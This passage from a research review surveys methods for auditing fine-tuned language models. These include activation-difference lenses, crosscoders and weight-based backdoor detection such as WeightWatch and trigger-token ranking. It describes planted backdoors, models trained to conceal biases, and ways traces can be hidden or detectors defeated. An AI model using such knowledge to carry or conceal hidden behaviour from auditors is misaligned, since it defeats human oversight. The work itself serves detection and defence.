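Other experiments show that models can learn to refuse without relying on the original direction. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) trained models to refuse while often removing the refusal direction from their activations. When they removed the direction during testing, Llama 3 8B trained this way gave harmful answers to 10.4% of requests, compared with 50.8% after ordinary training on the same refusals. Supervised fine-tuning of an edited model creates a similar situation by accident, because the training data contains refusals and the edit suppresses the usual direction. But Yu and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmful requests, far more than the few hundred refusals in OpenOrca.

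Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, found something similar without removing any direction during training. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on three ordinary tasks in sequence, with examples of refusal mixed in. The resulting model still refused most harmful requests after they removed the refusal direction extracted from it. In Mistral-7B, they compared this training with a method that keeps the model's output scores close to the original's. Training on refusals rotated the refusal direction more than the other method did, yet it reduced harmful answers by an average of 51.1 percentage points, compared with 5.4. Like an intact edit, a well-preserved refusal direction is therefore not a reliable predictor of behaviour.

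Training can also produce the same behaviour by changing different layers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, studied models that had stopped refusing after harmful fine-tuning. Copying the original model's activations into these models at a certain depth restored refusal. But when they froze all the layers up to that depth and repeated the fine-tuning, refusal still disappeared, through changes in later layers.

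Refusal restored by training may be less durable than the original. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training safe behaviour back into a version of Llama 3 8B that does not refuse, then fine-tuning the retrained model on harmless conversations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmfulness of one such model's answers rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original safety-trained model stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. The paper suggests, but does not test, that the added safety was a small weight update that further training easily overrode. The models Glass and colleagues studied regained refusal through different training, and fine-tuning them again would show whether their refusal lasts longer.

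## Identifying a fine-tune from activation differences

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew what the fine-tuning was for before they examined the model. An auditor may have only the weights from before and after fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that an auditor can often identify the subject of a narrow fine-tune from differences between the two models' activations on unrelated text. The trace is clear partly because the training data was uniform, which limits what we can learn about ordinary models from these ones.

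### Turning an activation difference into words

The method, called the activation difference lens, runs the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of general web text. For each of the first five tokens, it records the difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer. Averaging these differences over the samples gives five vectors, one for each position.

The lens translates these vectors into tokens in two ways. The logit lens treats a vector as if it were the model's final activation and computes which tokens it would make likely. Patchscope gives the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats a few words in a pattern (man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello) and ends with a question mark. At the question mark, the experimenters replace the middle-layer activation with the rescaled difference vector and record which tokens the model predicts next. If the vector represents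 baking, the model tends to predict words about baking. The example words can show up in the results, so the experimenters use three different prompts and keep only tokens that rank highly in all of them.

The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing at the middle layer as at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a variant without this assumption. The variant first multiplies the activation difference by the derivative of the final activation with respect to the middle one, which estimates the change that would reach the output.

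In the last step, steering, the experimenters add the difference vector to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token while it answers 20 everyday prompts. They use roughly the greatest strength at which the answers stay coherent. Steering exaggerates whatever the fine-tune added.

One of the test models was Qwen2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice. Patchscope's most likely token was "stocks", followed by "these", "options", "investments" and "high". One of the 20 prompts asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and the steered model's answer began, "Triple the risk to make returns? High-growth stocks help you earn big." From results like these, an auditing agent (a language model that can run its own tests) concluded that the training data was about speculative investing and promoted risky strategies. It added that the model recommends extreme risks even outside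 finance. This answer scored 5 out of 5.

### A test on 33 models

Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, for example that Kansas voters approved an abortion ban in 2022. Six had been trained on harmful advice, and six to give hints about a secret word in a game. The last had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

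The auditing agent, GPT-5, received the lens's tokens and the steered answers. In some runs it could also send a few prompts to both models. The control agents received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could send up to 50 prompts of their own, but had no information about activations. Another language model, which knew the true purpose of each fine-tune, graded the agents' conclusions from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, a grade of 2 required only the rough topic, and higher grades required specific facts. For the harmful-advice models, a 5 required the topic and a clear statement that the training was unsafe and might misalign the model.

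| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the lens identified the broad purpose more than twice as often as the control agent (91% against 39%) and specific details 30 times as often (30% against 1%). The 30-fold ratio is imprecise because the control agent almost never identified specific details. In a single run with a weaker version of GPT-5, the agent with the lens earned a grade of 4 or higher ten times as often as the control agent (60% against 6%).

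The advantage also varied between types of model. The lens by itself was enough to identify the love of cats, but it reliably revealed harmful training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six harmful-advice models. Prompting worked well on the secret-word models, whose responses openly described their game.

Full fine-tuning left a slightly stronger trace than adapters did, so the trace isn't a product of low-rank training. It also remained detectable when the researchers compared the narrowly fine-tuned chat models with the original pretrained models, even though that difference also includes the effects of all the chat training.

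Newer methods describe activation differences in sentences instead of lists of tokens. One of these, from *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), named the secret word for most of the secret-word models. But it was worse than the lens on emergent misalignment, possibly because its descriptions focused more on the format of the text than on the subject of the training.

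### Why the trace appears on unrelated text

If every training document is about cakes, a constant shift that makes baking words more likely reduces the loss on all of them. The model can therefore learn to add the shift everywhere, much as the single-layer adapters described earlier learned to add nearly constant vectors.

Averaging makes such a shift easy to see. The activation difference on one text is c + v, where c is the same for all texts and v varies around zero. Over n independent texts, the average of v shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so with 10,000 texts it is about a hundredth as long as a typical v. Even if c is only a tenth as long as a typical v, it will be about ten times as long as the average of v. To isolate c in models that process images, *The Illusion of Expertise* (2026) also uses blank, shuffled and random-noise images, which have no coherent content for the fine-tuned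 model to respond to.

To test whether the constant shift helps the model predict its training data, Minder and colleagues ran both models on the same text and replaced only the part of the fine-tuned activation along the average difference. If P projects onto that direction, the new activation is

P·h_base + (I − P)·h_fine-tuned.

For example, if the direction is (1, 0), the base activation is (1, 4) and the fine-tuned activation is (5, 6), the result is (1, 6).

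This replacement increased the loss on the training documents in all three models tested. On ordinary text, it reduced the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, as one would expect if the shift were a form of overfitting. In the Gemma model, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but replacing other directions had a similar effect. Replacing control directions, taken from differences between activations at random pairs of tokens, generally had little effect.

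The experiment shows that the trace affects the model's predictions. It measured only the loss on the documents, so it doesn't show whether the trace produces the false beliefs. The researchers also tried projecting the five average differences out of the middle layer during training. This weakened the trace only modestly, so the model probably learned much of the same shift in other ways.

### Mixing in ordinary data

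If the trace comes from uniform data, adding unrelated text should weaken it, because a shift towards baking words increases the loss on that text. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. Just 4,000 samples weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts of both, no agent's average grade was above 2 on any model.

Mixing sometimes also weakened what the model learned. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the control level with just 4,000 added samples, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This weakening was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models.

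In the emergent misalignment case, mixing ordinary conversations into the harmful advice weakened the trace, though agents with the lens still did better than those limited to prompting. The models remained nearly as misaligned as before, so a weak trace is not evidence that the behaviour is weak.

Mixing also hides the fine-tune less well from other methods. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the models' output scores for every possible next token. It lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position in a set of general texts, then counts how often each token appears in the lists. This method found more relevant tokens than the lens at every mixing ratio tested, up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data, and helped an auditing agent more.

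The score comparison can reveal changes that never appear in the model's answers. If the probability of "chocolate" rises from one in 100 million to one in a million, the model will still almost never write it. But its score has risen by about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) relative to the other tokens, which may be enough to put it on the list. In a 70-billion-parameter model trained to have 52 biases and then conceal them, the method found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. One of these tokens was "chocolate", which relates to the model's false belief that the models used to score answers in training give higher scores to recipes containing it.

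### Narrow models as evidence about ordinary training

Researchers often test auditing methods on narrowly fine-tuned models because they know the correct answer. The results apply to ordinary post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, only if both kinds of training leave similar traces. Minder and colleagues found no clear trace when they compared the pretrained and chat versions of three models, and only a weak one in models adapted to medical, food or satellite images using more varied training data. They concluded that the clear traces are specific to narrow fine-tuning and recommended mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training data for test models.

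However, mixing unrelated data into the training may not be enough to make the tests realistic. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (*The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026) trained models with about 1 billion parameters to have one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. Their main auditing tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data substantially reduced the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, increased it in two and made little difference in four.

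The two studies used different tools, which may explain part of the disagreement. Controlling how often the quirk appears also prevents mixing from hiding it by weakening the behaviour. Weakening can't fully explain the earlier result, because the Qwen and Gemma models kept most of their false beliefs.

Other changes in training made more difference than mixing did. When Szablewski and colleagues built the quirk into a model's original post-training data, the oracle identified it only 10.8% of the time on average. When they trained fresh models on answers written by the quirky ones, the oracle's accuracy was 16.3%, compared with 41.1% for models trained on the quirk directly. One possible reason is that the fresh models learned from ordinary-looking answers instead of artificial training documents. An auditing method that succeeds on one narrow test model may therefore fail on another with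 the same behaviour. The experiments used only small models, so these differences could be bigger or smaller in large ones.

### Crosscoders and the problem of small changes

The lens gives one average vector for each position, which can combine several changes or miss those that appear only on some texts. A crosscoder tries to separate the changes into features. It is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but learns one dictionary for two models. For each pair of activations, it computes a single list of feature strengths z and keeps only the strongest. It then uses a separate set of directions to reconstruct each model's activation:

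x_base ≈ D_base·z and x_fine-tuned ≈ D_fine-tuned·z.

Each feature therefore has one direction in each model. If the two directions have similar lengths, the models share the feature. If the direction has length 0.1 in the base model and 2 in the fine-tuned model, the feature belongs almost entirely to the fine-tuned model.

Crosscoders often miss narrow fine-tunes because they are trained to minimise reconstruction error. Suppose a shared feature has length 10 and is active on 10% of tokens, while a feature created by fine-tuning has length 1 and is active on 1%. Omitting the shared feature adds 0.1 × 10² = 10 to the average squared error, but omitting the fine-tuning feature adds only 0.01 × 1² = 0.01. Even a shift of length 1 on every token would add only 1. Only a few features can be active at once, so training favours those the models share.

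In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) add a second error term for the difference between the two models' activations. Whatever the models share cancels out in this difference. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and only these features can reduce the new term. They also train the crosscoder partly on answers written by each model, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more prominent.

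Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models of the same four types as in the lens experiment. For each, they examined the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model. The method found features that could steer the trained behaviour, and they report that it matched the lens without an auditing agent. In models with emergent misalignment, one feature resembled the toxic persona described earlier and another concerned refusal. By default, the crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data, which an auditor may not have, but leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

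### Modelling the change in computation

A crosscoder describes how activations differ, including differences that a layer merely inherits from earlier ones. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, instead model how the computation in each MLP changed. They keep the base model's MLP and add a small network T beside it, so that

MLP_fine-tuned(x) ≈ MLP_base(x) + T(x).

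T is a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature represents part of the change, so researchers don't need to decide afterwards which features the models share.

They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version trained to reason at length, a much broader fine-tune than those in the lens experiment. Combining the base model's MLPs with the rest of the reasoning model gave a hybrid whose most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's 28.5% of the time. Adding the sparsest version of T reduced this to 13.6%, with an average of only 0.1 active features per token.

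In a somewhat denser version, only about 9% of the features related directly to reasoning behaviour. About 37% concerned technical subjects, and 48% resembled features found in any language model. The habit of writing words such as "Wait" depended on about 5,600 features, or 2.5% of the total. Removing these features shortened the answers by more than half and did not reduce accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Much of the computation behind the habit used the base model's weights.

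The method doesn't explain changes in attention, because the hybrid copies its attention weights from the reasoning model. A feature also doesn't show whether the MLP learned something new or only rescaled or rotated an existing output.

### Comparing the models' answers

An auditor can also ask a language model to compare the two models' answers, which requires no access to weights or activations. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected answers to 1,000 real user prompts. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the method grouped similar differences and summarised each group as a hypothesis. They compared this with a method that passes the answers through another model's sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often in one model's answers. Both methods use only the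 answers, so the study doesn't compare either with the lens or crosscoders.

The hypotheses from the two methods were about equally accurate on new prompts and about equally interesting, as rated by language models. The simple comparison gave more general descriptions, such as greater use of tables, while the autoencoder method identified the characters that form tables.

Both methods found the harmful advice in a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on risky financial advice. Only the simple comparison found that the model's answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The hypothesis about harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of test prompts, but it always identified the right model. At that rate, 50 ordinary prompts would produce fewer than two examples, while 1,000 would produce about 34. In the lens experiment, the agents limited to prompting could choose their questions, but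 comparing more answers might still have been a stronger control.

Neither method detected the trained behaviour in a Gemma model that assumed its user was female. The model never made this assumption explicit in its answers to these prompts, and both methods instead reported side effects of training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this. Activation differences may also miss a behaviour that needs a trigger, since ordinary text may not set it off.

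## Identifying a backdoor from weight differences

Running a model seldom reveals a backdoor, because the hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains the trigger phrase, which an auditor doesn't know. The changed weights are present whatever the input, so researchers have looked for backdoors in the weight difference. One method from November 2026 identified part of the trigger in all 14 models in its main test. However, undoing the weight changes that had revealed the trigger left the backdoor working almost perfectly.

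### Why activation comparisons can miss a backdoor

Suppose a backdoor is a rank-one weight difference p·qᵀ, and q·x is zero at every token except the trigger. On text without the trigger, the activation difference is exactly zero, however many samples the auditor uses. The weight difference doesn't depend on the text, so its singular vectors and strengths stay the same. Similarly, update 1 in the four-by-four example would be invisible on test inputs whose entries sum to zero, but subtracting the matrices would reveal sixteen entries of 0.5.

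A few triggered prompts may not be enough to identify a backdoor from activations. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, studied a chat model that complies with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a trigger. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. This separated the triggered prompts from the others when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included 10.

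The size of the activation difference also did not reliably show whether a prompt contained the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan tested it on five models with backdoors planted by reinforcement learning, using a threshold that flagged about 2% of ordinary prompts. It flagged between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, and 39% to 85% of harmful prompts without a trigger. The same fine-tuning had taught the models to refuse such harmful prompts, which changed their activations too.

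Real backdoors are often less well hidden than the one in the rank-one example, because training can also slightly change how the model processes text without the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compared weights, activations and output probabilities on the same backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. When nobody had tried to conceal the backdoor, comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method. Comparisons of outputs and activations failed when the backdoor left no trace on ordinary text.

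### Singular vectors as alarms

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, monitors a model while people use it:

1. Compute ΔW for each attention output matrix and for the last matrix of each MLP.
2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions of each ΔW, which gives 40 directions per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and measure the cosine between each token's activation and each direction. Record the lowest and highest values for every direction.
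4. Flag any later text in which a token's cosine falls outside the recorded range.

A simple case shows why a strong singular vector might correspond to a backdoor. Suppose that training changes a matrix only to alter its output on one fixed input v, such as the activation at a trigger token. Each step of gradient descent changes the matrix by −η·g·vᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the output and η is the learning rate. Since v is the same at every step, the total change after T steps is

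ΔW = −η·(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)·vᵀ.

If the trigger were the only input during fine-tuning, the weight difference would be a rank-one matrix. When the trigger appears, this matrix adds an unusually large component to the activation, along the sum of the gradients at the layer's output. Ordinary fine-tuning data contains many other inputs, so in practice the backdoor would be one of several strong directions in the weight difference.

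The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more texts. If n texts come from the same source, the newest has a 1 in n chance of having the highest cosine with a given direction, and the same chance of having the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 texts. The measured rates were lower, perhaps because the same unusual texts set the extremes for many directions.

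The tests used versions of Llama 2 7B with nine kinds of backdoor and calibrated the monitor on about 50,000 conversations.

| Backdoored models | Triggered answers flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Adapter, any one of three trigger words | 66.7% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 93.3–100% | 0.6% |
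| Reinforcement learning, average of five models | 99.8% | 0.7% |

Zhong and Raghunathan's overall range of 93% to 100% excludes the adapter with three trigger words. They suggest that this adapter did badly because two of its words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary conversations and had already widened the normal ranges. To check, they trained another adapter with rarer words. The share of triggered prompts flagged before the model began its answer rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 66.7% to 69.7%, so common words explain only part of the failure. In the fully fine-tuned models, all the misses came from versions saved early in training, around or before the time the backdoor fully formed.

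WeightWatch needs no examples of the trigger in advance, but it can't raise an alarm until someone uses the trigger. Before release, an auditor can read the conversations that produced the most extreme cosines, but this won't reveal a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. Each flagged text also widens the normal range, so a second use of the same trigger may pass unnoticed unless someone acts on the first alarm.

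*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* translates such directions into words without the trigger. Its best version first estimates how the later layers would transform each direction. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the hidden behaviour then appeared among the first ten tokens. Computing this score requires knowing the right word beforehand, but an auditor would have to recognise it among many unrelated ones.

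### Reading the trigger itself

WeightWatch examines what the changed matrices write to the residual stream. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, instead examines the matrices that read from it and looks for the token that the changes affect most.

Khilar fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities. The user often suggested a wrong answer, and the model normally corrected it. If the prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the model agreed with the user instead. The training data also paired similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally" and "Basalt ledger", with honest answers, so a method that only detected special phrases would often name the wrong one. Training left the table of token embeddings unchanged, so comparing embeddings could not reveal the trigger.

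The method never runs the suspect model. It runs the base model once on every token in the vocabulary, placed after five neutral sentence openings, and averages the results. This gives x(k), the typical input to a given matrix when the current token is k. The score of token k is

σ(k) = the average of ‖D·x(k)‖ over a group of matrices in one layer.

D is a weight matrix from the suspect model minus the same matrix from a clean fine-tune, which is a model fine-tuned from the same base without a backdoor. Subtracting the clean fine-tune instead of the base also removes some of the changes that fine-tuning normally causes.

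The raw scores are nearly useless, because every fine-tune of a given base model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares pairs of clean fine-tunes in the same way and computes

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of token k's score over the clean pairs. Suppose "the" scores 9 in the suspect and averages 8.5 in the clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 1. Its z is 0.5. If "ledger" scores only 4 but averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is 6. "Ledger" then ranks higher, although the weight changes affect "the" more strongly.

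The method scores each token by its highest z across the scanned groups of matrices, which are all in early layers. It then returns the highest-scoring token made up of three or more letters and nothing else. For "Quartz ledger:" it returned "ledger", from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It was also part of the trigger in six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar reports separately because they learned the task poorly. The 14 models contain only six trigger phrases, each trained with two or three random seeds. Khilar fixed the scoring method before creating these phrases, though experiments with two of them influenced the choice of layers. In a separate comparison on three triggers, the method found all three with standardised scores and none with raw scores.

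An attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it. Khilar also cites proofs that some backdoors are undetectable even to an auditor who has all the weights. Those proofs assume the attacker constructs the weights directly, so they may not apply to backdoors learned through ordinary fine-tuning.

### Restoring the weights leaves the backdoor

To test whether the scanned weights produce the backdoor, Khilar reset all of them to their base values. The model still followed the user's wrong suggestion on 97% of triggered prompts. The weight changes that revealed the trigger were therefore not necessary for the behaviour.

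This is possible because fine-tuning changed much more than the scan covers. The scan includes only the matrices that read from the residual stream, in every second layer of the early part of the network. The changes outside the scan were enough to keep the backdoor working. In other tests, Khilar reset the early layers cumulatively. Removing the backdoor this way took the first 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models. No block of four neighbouring layers was necessary for the backdoor to work.

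A backdoor's trace in the weights can also outlast the behaviour. One Qwen model lost its backdoor during later training on clean data, but the method still ranked the backdoor's trigger first.

Knowing the token still made it possible to remove most of the backdoors. Khilar projected the token's direction out of matrices in layers 0 to 5, a rank-one edit to each. This edit removes the direction from the matrices' inputs, unlike the refusal edit described earlier, which removed a direction from their outputs. The table gives averages over 17 models used in developing the method.

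| Change to the model | Follows wrong suggestions, with trigger | Correct answers, without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% |
| One more pass of clean training | 99% | 87% |
| Edit for a random token | 65% | 84% |
| Edit for the recovered token | 14% | 82% |

The last row averages very different outcomes. The edit removed the backdoor with little other damage in 14 of the 17 models. In two of the other three, the scan had apparently identified the wrong word, and the backdoor remained fully intact. The random edits also had some effect, so the improvement isn't entirely specific to the trigger.

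Deleting the recovered token from the prompt worked about as well as the edit. Across six other triggers, deletion reduced the backdoor's success rate to 5% on average, compared with 10% for the edit. This suggests that the edit, like deletion, hides the token from the early layers and doesn't reverse what fine-tuning changed.

Hase and others had already argued in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that locating a behaviour and editing it are different problems. Researchers often test where a model stores something by editing that place and checking whether the behaviour changes. Hase and others point out that a successful edit doesn't show that the place is necessary for the behaviour or the best place to edit. Khilar's edit, for example, succeeded in layers where restoring the changed weights had failed.

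The trace may not be specific to backdoors. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* also ranks tokens by how strongly the changed matrices read them, and compares the backdoored model with a control trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The trigger ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. However, in a similar check by Khilar, using raw scores measured against the base model, one trigger word ranked 107th in a model trained on honest answers and between first and fifth in three backdoored models. A high rank shows that the model learned to detect a phrase, but the auditor still has to run the model with that phrase to see what it does.

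### A one-page summary for a language model

A list of tokens is useful only if someone can recognise what is suspicious about it. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave this task to GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It reviewed versions of Gemma 3 270M that write code for web requests. When the prompt contains a phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial", the main backdoor changes the request's destination from an address ending in ".test" to one ending in ".invalid".

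A script first turns the weight difference into a page with two tables of 40 rows each. It runs no text through either model.

- The directions table covers the matrices that write to the residual stream in every layer. For each, the script takes the 16 strongest output directions of ΔW and finds the vocabulary tokens that align best with them. It also includes the MLP neurons whose output weights changed most.
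- The answer-token table covers only the last layer's MLP. The script takes the 115 different tokens in a set of example answers and feeds each one's embedding to the old and new versions of this MLP. It then lists the five tokens whose scores rose most.

In one backdoored model, the second table showed that the token "test" raised the score of "invalid". This did not happen in any of 22 clean fine-tunes. Most other rows in the table contained punctuation and code fragments.

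The reviewing model reads this page, six example tasks and a brief describing what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It estimates the probability that the fine-tune does something else that affects security, and flags the fine-tuned model if the estimate exceeds 50%.

GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). When the rows about ".invalid" were removed, it flagged none of the 47, but it still flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were removed. It flagged only one of the 47 when the brief allowed the change of address. Its verdict therefore depended on the relevant rows and on the model's intended purpose.

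The page cannot show the trigger, because the script examines one token at a time and cannot detect when the effect occurs. Khilar's method, by contrast, identifies part of the trigger but not its effect.

The method worked much less well on backdoors unlike the one Bulut had designed it for.

| Hidden change | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Address changed to ".invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| Address changed to ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
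| Address changed to ".example" | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request added | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful changes proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |

Most of the detection ability may come from the script rather than the reviewing model. A simple rule that looks for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, though it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Over a wider set of tests, the rule averaged 88.8% correct and GPT-6 Astra 92.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reviewing model still has to be good enough to use the page, since a smaller open model flagged none of the 47.

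### Why the review missed every adapter

Bulut also planted the main backdoor in 48 low-rank adapters. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of them from the weight summary, although the adapters had learned the backdoor.

The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the last MLP was the same before and after fine-tuning. The answer-token table compares the old and new versions of this MLP on the same inputs, so it was empty. The MLP's output could still change during normal use, because the changed attention layers alter its input. The table leaves out this change because both versions receive the same token embedding.

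The directions table covered the attention outputs, but a form of "invalid" appeared in it on only 7 of the 48 pages, and the reviewer flagged none of those. All seven came from rank-8 adapters. A rank-8 change to an output matrix has at most eight output directions, so the 16 listed on each page include all of them. The low rank of the change did not make the backdoor easy to read. The table compares the directions directly with the vocabulary, so it may not show the backdoor clearly if later layers turn what the attention layers write into the word "invalid".

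The table also omits changes to attention queries and keys, which determine the tokens a head reads. These changes can matter for a backdoor. In the earlier experiment, where one constant vector acted only when a trigger was present, restoring the old queries stopped the backdoor.

Comparing the models' outputs identified most of the adapters. Bulut ran the base and fine-tuned models on the six example tasks with their correct answers, which took twelve forward passes. At each position, a script listed the tokens that were at least twice as likely after fine-tuning, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed this list instead of the weight summary.

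| Backdoored models flagged | From the weights | From the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |

On the adapters without a backdoor, the output comparison raised one false alarm in 48. None of the example tasks contained a trigger, so the backdoors must have slightly changed the models' predictions on ordinary text. For example, a model might still write ".test" every time but give ".invalid" a higher probability than before. Bulut did not design the backdoors to avoid such changes, and a better-hidden one might escape the output comparison.

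Despite this result, backdoors in other adapters may be readable from weights. WeightWatch, which also uses singular vectors, detected every triggered answer from four of the five adapters it was tested on. But it had the advantage of running while the trigger was in use, and those adapters were for a much larger model and had a different backdoor.

### What the methods require

All three methods need the base model's weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried WeightWatch on the fine-tuned weights alone, it still detected every trigger in two of five models but did no better than chance in another. They had to accept false alarms on about 10% of ordinary conversations in this test.

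| Method | Also needs | What it identifies | Model size in backdoor tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeightWatch | about 50,000 ordinary conversations | text that contains the trigger | 7 billion |
| Khilar's token ranking | six clean fine-tunes | one token of the trigger | 0.36 to 0.5 billion |
| Bulut's review | clean fine-tunes (22 for one table, 30 for the other), example tasks and a brief | the new output | 0.27 billion, with a small test at 1 billion |

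Clean fine-tunes show which weight changes are normal, but an auditor has to train them, and they may not match the suspect model. Khilar's method worked even when the clean fine-tunes were trained on a different task. The learning rate mattered more when Khilar used the highest z to test whether a model had a backdoor. The test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight differences to a standard size removed these false alarms. Bulut trained all the clean fine-tunes with the same settings as the suspects, so it isn't known how well Bulut's method works when the settings differ.

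In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about the raw weights of tiny transformers, without a base model for comparison. The training examples had harmless faults but no backdoors. The trained model gave a randomly chosen backdoored transformer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one 93% of the time for one type of backdoor, and 81% of the time across four types.

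When the oracle detected 94% of the backdoored models of the first type, it also flagged 20% of the clean ones. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, then among 10,000 models it would correctly flag 94 and wrongly flag 1,980. At the rates Bulut measured for the main backdoor, the weight summary would correctly flag about 85 and wrongly flag about 217. False alarms would outnumber real backdoors with either method.

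The transformers in that study had only about 2,000 parameters. General-purpose models also struggle to read more than a few thousand raw weights. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, asked GPT-6 Astra to find relationships planted in networks that predict patients' risk of death. Without tools, it was reliable on networks of 353 weights but not on those of 3,457. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did equally well when the tool gave access only to the network's predictions. But those networks have at most 20 inputs, which makes it easy to try many combinations. Searching for an unknown trigger phrase in a language model is much harder.

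Weight analysis may also be less effective on large models than it appears to be on small ones. Khilar cites a detector for backdoored adapters that ranked every backdoored model above every clean one at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, it ranked a random backdoored model above a random clean one only 65% of the time. However, in Bulut's small test at 1 billion parameters, the row that revealed the backdoor stood out about twice as much as in the smaller model, and the reviewer flagged all nine backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones.
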